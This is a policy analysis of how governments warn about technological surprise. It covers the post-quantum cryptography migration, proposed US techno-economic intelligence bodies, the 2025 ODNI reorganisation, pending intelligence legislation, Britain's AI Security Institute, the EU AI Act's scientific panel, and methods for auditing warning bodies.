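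Reviews after a surprise should cover decision makers as well as analysts. Langan Riekhof and Lin suggest asking why officials did not heed warnings, why no contingency plan existed and what the consequences of inaction were. But officials who fear blame may act on every warning, or avoid receiving any in writing. Reviewers should therefore judge a decision by what the official knew at the time, and examine preparations for events that did not happen. The Cipher Brief's article also calls on leaders to defend subordinates who acted sensibly on a warning that proved wrong. All of this requires a dated record of the warning, the probability it gave and the reasons for the response.

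Davis would involve policy officials much earlier, when analysts choose subjects and follow trends. People are more likely to act on a conclusion they helped to reach. But officials might then steer analysts away from dangers that would embarrass them, so analysts should keep the right to add their own subjects.

### Replacing encryption before anyone knows the date

Most secure internet connections depend on RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which rely on mathematical problems thought to be too hard for ordinary computers. A large enough quantum computer could solve them. Nobody knows when one will exist, but governments are already moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is based on different mathematical problems. American federal systems are due to formally phase out RSA by 2030, according to CyberScoop.

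Encryption has to be replaced long before a machine can break it, because an adversary can copy encrypted messages today and read them later. If a message must stay secret for ten years and replacing the encryption takes five, the replacement has to begin fifteen years before the first such machine exists. By the time anyone could confidently predict that date, it would be too late to protect much of the data.

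Two separate discoveries tested this policy in late 2026. The first concerned the replacement standards, several of which rely on lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. On 30 November Anthropic published a quantum attack on some structured lattice problems that an unreleased Claude model had found. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a panel of cryptographers, explains why this does not break the two main standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The computation the attack needs grows much more slowly than expected as each structured component of the lattice gets larger, but the standards fix that size at 256 and gain strength by adding components. Breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks need, and those are already impractical.

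The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep migrating, because a quantum computer could break the old systems with far fewer resources. It also recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes based on different mathematics, and designing systems so that engineers can replace a scheme quickly. The US standards agency NIST calls this last ability crypto agility in *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025).

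The second discovery concerned the encryption now in use. On 2 December the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration to post-quantum cryptography immediately. Its announcement, quoted in Tsai's *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (2026), said that AI companies had disclosed findings that affect some current systems. An accompanying US statement said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", according to EconoTimes' *NSA Urges National Security Systems to Shift to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), and British officials also said there was no immediate threat. Eight technology companies endorsed the advice in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). The next day NIST (2026) said that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate"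 the migration.

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI gave a little more detail. Each had found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect the post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies would not publish their methods. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet company, had said after a briefing that people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected.

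Officials told organisations clearly what to do, but the warning was weak in most other respects. They gave no probability, no date and few details of the danger. They had good reason to withhold details that would help attackers, but readers had to reconcile "immediately" with "no immediate threat". The two are compatible if nobody can yet exploit the weaknesses widely and the repair takes years.

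Outsiders could not check the claim, and AI companies gain when people believe their models are powerful. But Anthropic and OpenAI also moved up their own migration from several years away to the first half of 2027. Migrating sooner is expensive, so the decision to do it is better evidence than the claim alone.

The planners had prepared for a quantum computer, but the first urgent danger came from AI. Moving to the post-quantum standards addressed both threats, which is a good argument for preparation over prediction. This was partly luck, since the new weaknesses might have been in the post-quantum standards instead. The lattice attack shows that those standards can weaken too, so organisations that can swap algorithms quickly are safer than those that only install the new ones.

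Speeding up the migration probably passes the test for action even if a serious break before 2030 is unlikely. Suppose the migration costs 10, of which 8 would be spent by 2030 anyway, and finishing early would halve a loss of 200 from such a break. The extra cost is 2, so speeding up is worthwhile if the chance of the break is above 2 percent. Rushed installation can cause failures or leave new security holes, which is a reason to start with the most sensitive systems.

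Migration cannot protect messages that adversaries have already copied. In May 2026, Langan Riekhof and Lin suggested that agencies assume those secrets will come out and work out the consequences now. An agency could list the old messages that would do the most harm if read, then change whatever still depends on their secrecy, such as a source's cover or a war plan.

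## Organising techno-economic intelligence

The National Security Agency already sets the rules for national security systems, so it could tell their operators to replace their encryption. No American agency has the same responsibility for warning about foreign batteries, chips or AI models. Reformers have proposed five main ways to fill this gap.

The proposals overlap, and the Special Competitive Studies Project has argued for versions of several at once. Most of the proposals do not specify details such as staffing, so some entries in the table are inferences.

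| Design | Mandate | Staff | Access to secrets | Contact with industry | Customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Techno-Economic Intelligence Center | Warn of economic threats and forecast rivals' moves | Analysts trained in business and technology | Full | Sends warnings to companies | White House, economic departments, industry |
| Separate open-source agency | Collect, buy, translate and share public and commercial data | Professional collectors, some without clearances | Limited | Buys data | Intelligence agencies, other departments, researchers |
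| Centre outside the clearance system | Compare American and foreign technology | Scientists and business experts without clearances | None | Unrestricted | Any department, Congress, the public |
| Public-private partnership | Combine market knowledge with intelligence | Mostly employees of companies, banks and universities | Selected briefings | Constant | Government and the partners |
| Stronger units in existing agencies | Answer the department's own questions | Current officials and specialist recruits | Full | Through the department's contacts | The parent department |

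### A national centre

The Special Competitive Studies Project describes its proposed centre as an economic "nerve center" for policymakers. The centre would use AI to process economic data, produce forecasts, and warn companies about threats such as the theft of their technology. It would also look for opportunities to put economic pressure on rivals.

The best argument for a centre is that one organisation would be accountable for the result. Judging DeepSeek required knowledge of chips, Chinese finance and AI software, and no agency had a clear duty to combine them.

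The main objection is duplication. Analysts with business skills are scarce, so a centre would probably recruit them from the CIA, the Treasury and Commerce, leaving those agencies weaker. The centre would also add another office that has to approve a warning.

Having the centre look for ways to put pressure on rivals would add a political problem, because an analyst who had recommended a sanction would later have to judge whether it was working. It would be safer for policymakers to propose measures and for the centre only to forecast their effects.

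### A separate open-source agency

People have called for a better American open-source intelligence organisation since at least 1969. The Special Competitive Studies Project would accept an independent agency, a nineteenth member of the intelligence community or a coordinating office under the Director of National Intelligence. It cares more about what the organisation can do, including whether it can collect its own information, employ people with and without security clearances, and give outside researchers access to its material.

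The case for a separate agency is that open-source collection takes skill. Chinese websites may demand a real name, a local telephone number or an official identity number. Site owners also move or delete pages once they learn that foreigners are reading them. A full-time collector can deal with these obstacles, but an analyst working to a deadline is unlikely to. A single agency could also buy a commercial database once for everyone.

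The most serious objection is the risk of surveilling citizens. Commercial data often includes information about Americans, and an agency created to buy data will always have a reason to buy more. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) records that in May 2026 the committee voted 9 to 8 against a proposal to stop intelligence contractors from collecting and selling certain location data. Technology warning depends far more on company accounts, patents and customs records than on anyone's movements, so a law barring the agency from buying personal location data would do little harm to its work.

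### A centre outside the clearance system

A centre that handled no classified information could hire people in weeks, including experts who have lived in China and would struggle to get a security clearance. Its staff could phone an engineer without first deciding whether the call counted as intelligence collection. They could compare American companies with foreign ones and publish the results, so that outsiders could find mistakes. CSET's complaint that intelligence law inhibits such comparisons supports this design.

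However, such a centre would not have found China's lithography prototype, and officials who are used to secret reports might ignore its work. Publishing its reports would also show rivals which sources to close. A few cleared liaison officers could carry the reports into the agencies and suggest questions to the centre, though they would have to be careful not to reveal secrets through those questions.

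The Special Competitive Studies Project suggests a cheap experiment that would help settle the argument. Agencies would set up teams of open-source analysts, give them AI tools and compare their work with classified reports on the same subjects. If the open-source teams did nearly as well on commercial technology, the case for a separate centre would be much stronger.

### A public-private partnership

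Banks, consultants and manufacturers already study Chinese companies because they have money at stake. The Special Competitive Studies Project wants the government to "leverage, not recreate" that work. Using it is the quickest way for the government to get business skills, which are hard to hire on federal pay. In 2022 the top salary for senior federal executives was $226,300, while some AI researchers had been earning more than $1 million for years. A reserve corps, in which experts would work for the government at least 38 days a year, might attract people who would not accept a permanent post.

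Techno-economic intelligence could end up serving favoured companies. A chipmaker that supplies evidence about a Chinese competitor may profit from the export controls that follow. Even knowing what the government is about to say can be valuable. A bank with a week's notice of the DeepSeek sell-off could have made a fortune.

American policy has long rejected spying for companies' benefit. A 2022 executive order on signals intelligence, for example, forbade collecting foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. A partnership would need similar rules. It could send each warning to every company in an industry at the same time, publish the names of its partners and make them declare their financial interests. But some partners would then have less reason to take part.

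### Stronger units in existing agencies

The most modest option is to improve existing arrangements. The Special Competitive Studies Project suggested a new office in the Commerce Department that would combine intelligence reports with data the department already collects from industry. The office would be close to the people who write export controls, so its analysts would know which decisions were coming, and it could start work within months.

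Urgent work could easily absorb it, though. Commerce both promotes American exports and restricts them, so its analysts could come under pressure from either side. Small experiments also tend to fade. The project cites Open Source Works, an earlier intelligence experiment that ended without measurably affecting the wider system.

The Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology, which Casey Blackburn led in 2024, is a partial version of this design. It sits under the Director of National Intelligence, so it can coordinate agencies but is further from the departments that make decisions.

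Strengthening the units is the best place to start, because it is cheap and easy to reverse. There would still be nobody to keep a shared archive or publish comparisons with American companies, but a small, unclassified centre could do both. A large national centre is harder to justify until someone has shown that well-staffed units cannot do the job.

### China's system for reading foreign science

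China has run a system of this kind since 1956, when it founded what is now the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China. It belongs to the Ministry of Science and Technology. Provinces, other ministries and the armed forces have similar organisations. Chinese has traditionally used one word, *qingbao*, for both information and intelligence, so the work is less associated with spying than it is in English.

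These organisations buy foreign journals, build databases, translate and summarise papers, and write studies of particular technologies for officials and laboratories. Science officers in Chinese embassies also report on foreign projects that Chinese organisations might want to join or buy. The main difference from the American approach is that the customers include the scientists and engineers who will use the information.

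CSET's figure of more than 60,000 staff probably includes many librarians, translators and database managers, so it should not be read as a count of spies. A 1991 Chinese textbook on collecting foreign defence science estimated that open sources could meet about 80 percent of needs. American experts have used nearly the same figure, but both estimates are hard to verify.

There is much less evidence that the system works than that it is large. China caught up in many fields while the system was running, but it also sent students abroad, attracted foreign factories, spent heavily on research and stole technology, and we can't observe how it would have done without the system. It is still reasonable to think the system helped, because a laboratory that reads about a method that worked can skip some of those that failed. The Soviet bomb programme gained in a similar way from knowing that a bomb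 was possible.

That benefit is greatest for a country that is behind, as the United States now is in some fields. The Special Competitive Studies Project wanted intelligence on Chinese research to inform the American government's research. This would be a different job from warning, because a researcher needs to know how a Chinese battery works, not when its price will disrupt a policy. The same translated papers could serve both jobs.

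A democracy could copy the permanent archive, the translation service and the career path for collectors. The United States' open-source service did something similar from the 1940s until 2013, publishing translations for the public. American scholars used them in research that informed policymakers. Reviving the service would be a fairly modest project now that AI can do most of the translation, although copyright and checking the translations would add to the cost.

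A techno-economic intelligence effort should not copy the Chinese state's power over companies. The Special Competitive Studies Project says that China's Ministry of State Security expects Chinese companies to deliver results on demand. A large collection system is also of little use if its staff cannot report bad news. The project cites Russia's security service, which had polling that showed most Ukrainians would resist an invasion but reportedly kept giving President Putin best-case outcomes.

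### The August 2025 cuts

In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganisation called ODNI 2.0. ODNI said the reorganisation would shrink the office by nearly half and save at least $700 million a year. The office had already shed more than 500 staff since Gabbard arrived.

The changes reduced or closed centres for foreign influence, weapons proliferation and biosecurity, and cyber threats. ODNI called all three redundant because the National Intelligence Council, which writes the community's most authoritative assessments, already followed their subjects. ODNI estimated that the changes to the three centres would save $46 million a year and that closing the National Intelligence University would save another $40 million, together about 12 percent of the total savings promised.

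Gabbard also abolished the Strategic Futures Group, which wrote *Global Trends*, a four-yearly public report on the world's long-term future. ODNI said it rejected the draft of the 2025 edition because the draft broke professional standards of analysis and pushed a political line that conflicted with all of the president's national security priorities.

A broken standard would be a good reason to correct or withdraw a report, but ODNI's fact sheet gives no example of one, and outsiders cannot check the claim without the draft. Agreement with the president's priorities is a poor test of a forecast, because a report on the next twenty years is most useful when it shows which of those priorities rest on doubtful assumptions.

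Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and frequent critic of the administration, agreed that the office needed reform but said he had no confidence in Gabbard to carry it out because of her own record of politicising intelligence. Still, closing the unit was a drastic response to one draft, even if the draft was bad. The director could have asked outside reviewers to test the draft against the published standards.

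*Global Trends* was easier to defend as a broad search than as a warning. The 2008 edition described how a new respiratory disease could cause a pandemic before 2025, but it gave officials no particular decision to make, and the world was badly prepared in 2020. Maria Langan Riekhof, who co-wrote the Hoover paper on technological surprise, directed the group when it produced the 2021 edition, so the paper's enthusiasm for foresight comes partly from a former practitioner.

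As part of the reorganisation, Gabbard also told IARPA, which had funded the forecasting tournaments and the FUSE programme, to work on near-term problems instead of "long-term concepts that may or may not be relevant". Near-term projects are easier to justify to a budget committee, but an agency that funds only quick results would probably never have started FUSE, which ran for about six years.

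### What the White House and Congress have already ordered

At about the same time, the administration was asking for more technology intelligence. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the intelligence agencies to work with the Energy Department, CAISI, the National Security Council and the White House science office to collect and share intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects that might affect national security. It named none of the five participants as leader, so it was unclear who would be responsible if they missed a project.

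The plan also called for regular assessments of how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI in their national security establishments. Such a comparison is a net assessment, and the request suggests that agencies can make one when the White House asks.

Congress added more specific duties in the 2026 intelligence act, which became law on 18 December 2025 as part of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

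| What the act requires | Deadline |
|---|---|
| A strategy for collecting intelligence on emerging technologies and sharing it with civilian departments | 16 February 2026 |
| A senior official for biotechnology in each of six agencies | 18 March 2026 |
| A manager for all intelligence collection on China, in a post that lasts until the end of 2030 | 16 June 2026 |
| Measures of how well six agencies are adopting new technology | 14 September 2026 |
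| A National Intelligence Estimate on China's advances in biotechnology | 18 December 2026 |

The sharing strategy addresses the old complaint that civilian departments were not treated as main customers. It covers departments responsible for export controls, research, public health and financial measures. However, the act requires only the strategy document, which does not give those departments any analysts.

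The biotechnology estimate is a more promising tool, because a National Intelligence Estimate requires the agencies to state a common judgement and shows where they disagree. It may also cover related fields of science. But the act does not require a comparison with American biotechnology, and the estimate goes to congressional committees with no requirement for a public version. Outsiders may therefore not learn whether it arrived on time or whether it was right.

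Congress also asked for an exact count of the people in each agency who work on biotechnology threats, and a separate count of those who work on biological weapons. This could be one of the act's most useful requirements, because an agency with forty experts on weapons and two on drug manufacturing is likely to miss a commercial breakthrough, however good its strategy is.

These orders conflict somewhat with the cuts. In August 2025 ODNI said that global health was outside its core mission and that its biosecurity centre was redundant. Four months later, Congress told it to do much more on biotechnology. The National Intelligence Council is responsible for the new estimate, but it was also supposed to absorb work from the centres that Gabbard cut.

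### The House and Senate bills for 2027

Neither the House nor the Senate intelligence committee proposed a national techno-economic centre in the published summary of its 2027 bill. The Senate committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would instead shrink ODNI further. It would authorise $568 million for the unclassified part of the office's management account, 16 percent less than the 2026 act did.

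| Subject | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Open sources | Report spending and staff numbers to Congress; improve sharing | No section on the subject |
| AI companies | More sharing of information on AI threats | A three-year NSA pilot to share intelligence with frontier developers |
| AI exports | Not in its summary | An intelligence assessment at least 90 days before a licence |
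| Skills | More training for open-source staff | Fellowships at technology companies; end ODNI's foreign-language programme |
| Analysis | Evaluate AI tools for open-source work | Put existing standards for analysis into law |

A House bill would require agencies to tell Congress how many people work on open-source intelligence in each programme, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026). The previous year's House bill contained a larger set of open-source reforms, but negotiators dropped them from the final law. Counting staff first is a sensible retreat, because nobody can judge whether open-source work is neglected without knowing what resources it gets.

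The Senate's proposed export assessment comes closest to tying intelligence to a decision. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, intelligence officers would tell the president and Congress what might happen if a buyer passed American AI chips, chipmaking machines or model weights to a third country, and how to check that the buyer kept to the terms. DeepSeek bought its H800 chips under rules that allowed the sale, and an assessment of the whole class of chip might have covered what a good engineer could do with them.

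But the rule would require an assessment before each licence. If Commerce received hundreds of applications a year, the National Intelligence Council would either delay ordinary trade by three months or copy the same assessment repeatedly. One assessment for each type of product and each country, updated when something important changed, would preserve most of the benefit.

The fellowships are another good idea. Intelligence officers would work at a technology company and then return, which addresses Beth Sanner's fear that people sent out for business training would never come back. Ending ODNI's language programme looks like a step backwards, even if individual agencies keep their own courses. The Senate bill would also narrow the legal definition of "intelligence" to foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. This would protect citizens, but it could make agencies more reluctant to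 compare foreign companies with American ones.

Both committees would restrict some contact with outsiders. The Senate bill would stop the management account from funding joint analysis with non-profit organisations that take money from foreign governments outside the Five Eyes. That might exclude a think tank with Dutch or Japanese support, even though the Netherlands and Japan make much of the world's chipmaking equipment. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) would cut off national intelligence money to the national laboratories unless they refused entry to people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran. Both proposals respond to real espionage risks, but agencies would learn less about foreign science if they met fewer foreign scientists.

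Congress usually passes the intelligence bill as part of the annual defence bill, as CyberScoop's *House intel bill includes provisions on state and local threat intelligence* notes. On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text for 2027. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) includes an intelligence act as one of its nine divisions. As of that date, both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it, so none of its provisions was law. The table describes the committees' versions, which negotiators can change.

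Jay Clayton, who by August held Gabbard's former post as Director of National Intelligence, would have to carry out whatever legislation passes. Some Republicans want to shrink the office much further.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain has built a warning body for one technology, AI. The AI Security Institute, part of the department for science and technology, began in 2023 as a government taskforce with £100 million. It hires engineers and researchers, some from leading AI companies. It is not a regulator, and it tests models before and after release under voluntary agreements with developers. It also works with Britain's defence laboratory and intelligence agencies, so its findings can reach people with access to classified information.

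The design has two advantages over an ordinary intelligence unit. The institute's staff can measure a capability directly instead of inferring it from purchases or papers, and they can publish much of what they find. In December 2025 the institute reported that AI models were completing apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. Anyone who read that knew, about four months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, that hacking ability was rising quickly, although the report did not identify the model or the date.

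The institute's main weakness is its limited access to models. It lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 because of another government's order, and companies can also decline to take part. It can test a Chinese open-weight model only once the model is public. The institute's parent department also wants to attract AI investment to Britain, which could make it awkward to publish an alarming result about an important investor. Publishing on a fixed timetable would make a missing result easier to notice.

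Its scope is also narrow, since a body that tests AI models cannot say when Chinese batteries will undercut British ones. The same method would work on products a government can buy and take apart, such as drones or phones, but not on a hidden factory.

Britain and the United States have started to share the work. For example, their institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. There is a precedent from 1952, when American officials found a Soviet listening device in their ambassador's office in Moscow and could not tell how it worked. The Special Competitive Studies Project recounts that they asked Britain's MI5, whose engineers figured it out and then built a version that four allied countries used.

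### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union relies more on law. Under its AI Act, a company that plans to sell a general-purpose model in Europe must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that training will pass 10^25 operations. Companies usually plan training in advance, so the notice can arrive before the model exists. The Commission's AI Office then supervises the company.

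The act also creates a panel of independent scientists who can send the Commission a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the Union. An alert has to give the relevant facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can respond by demanding documents, testing the model or, in serious cases, restricting its sale.

The law specifies who may give the warning, who receives it and what the recipient can do, so it addresses Grabo's complaint about warnings that never reach anyone. The scientists do not work for the officials they are alerting, which also protects the panel from some political pressure.

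However, the panel can warn only about what its members know, and independent scientists may have no access to a secret model. The law covers models that companies offer in Europe, so it would not apply to one that a company kept for its own research. Like other limits on computing power, the threshold will also cover fewer capable models as algorithms improve. Alerts also concern risks to Europeans, which are only part of what techno-economic intelligence covers. A cheap, safe foreign model could disrupt Europe's industrial plans without giving the panel grounds for an alert.

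### How to audit a warning body

ODNI justified its 2025 cuts mainly by the money they would save, while reformers mainly cite famous failures when they argue for new centres. Neither the savings nor the failures are evidence of whether a body gives useful warnings. The measures the 2026 act requires will not help much either, because they cover how well agencies adopt new technology for their own use.

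An audit needs a complete set of warnings, each with a date, a probability, a deadline and a named recipient. The body should seal each warning when it issues it so that nobody can alter it later. The audit also needs a separate list of what happened, because auditors would otherwise count only the surprises that newspapers reported. Each year, a panel that has not seen the warnings could compile this list by naming the foreign technology developments that most disrupted government plans.

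The table shows how three years of results might look. The numbers are illustrative.

| Measure | How to count it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | Warnings that came true by their deadline | 12 of 40 |
| False alarms | Warnings that did not | 28 of 40 |
| Misses | Important developments with no warning | 8 of 20 |
| Critical success index | 12 / (12 + 28 + 8) | 25% |
| Enough lead time | Hits that left time for the planned response | 9 of 12 |
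| Decisions changed | Hits after which an official did something different | 5 of 12 |

Suppose a warning body issues 40 warnings with an average stated probability of 30 percent, and 12 prove correct. The 28 false alarms are about as many as it told officials to expect, so auditors should compare results with the stated probabilities before they criticise anyone. Forty warnings are also too few for a firm verdict, because with 12 hits the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 percent.

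Lead time means little unless it is compared with the time a response would take. The sample DeepSeek warning dated 30 December 2024 came 21 days before R1's release. If testing the earlier V3 model takes 10 days, the warning left 11 days to spare, but if rewriting an export rule takes 180 days, it came 159 days too late. Auditors should record both results, because the same warning can be early enough for one official and too late for another.

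Changed decisions are the hardest to count because officials may claim they would have acted anyway. To address this, auditors can ask officials to write down their plans just before reading a warning and again a week later. Auditors also have to include decisions that a false alarm made worse. If the body in the table cost $60 million over three years, each of its five useful changes would have cost $12 million, not counting the cost of any needless preparations.

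Auditors should put warnings in a separate group if the government may have prevented the event. For example, if a warning about a chip loophole leads Commerce to close it, no Chinese company will train a model on those chips. For each warning in this group, auditors would check whether the recipient's action could plausibly have prevented the event. Otherwise the body that issued the warnings could claim every false alarm as a success.

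It would help to give a new centre's questions to an existing agency and a group of outside forecasters as well. A centre that does no better than either is hard to justify, even if its record looks respectable. The comparison would also show whether secret information improves warnings about civilian technology, a question that advocates on both sides mostly answer with assertions.

Auditors have to look for abuse as well as error. The 2026 act requires five intelligence agencies to survey their analysts about political bias for two years, and a new body could join that survey. The body should also keep every draft that a political appointee changed or stopped, along with records of its searches for information about Americans and its meetings with companies. An inspector general could check a random sample of these files without publishing classified information.

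The auditor should not work for the body or its parent agency. Congress would be an obvious recipient of the results, but it also struggles to get financial figures. Federal News Network reports that only one intelligence agency has passed a financial audit without reservations, although the law has required audited accounts since 2014. If an agency can't say what a programme cost, nobody can calculate how much it spent to produce a useful warning.

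Congress could also give any new body a fixed term, as it did with the China manager's post. Five years would allow time for perhaps sixty or seventy warnings at the rate in the table, and the body would then need a vote to continue. Staff might respond by avoiding long-range warnings that could not come true before the vote. Auditors could discourage this by scoring such warnings on whether the early signs they predicted had appeared.
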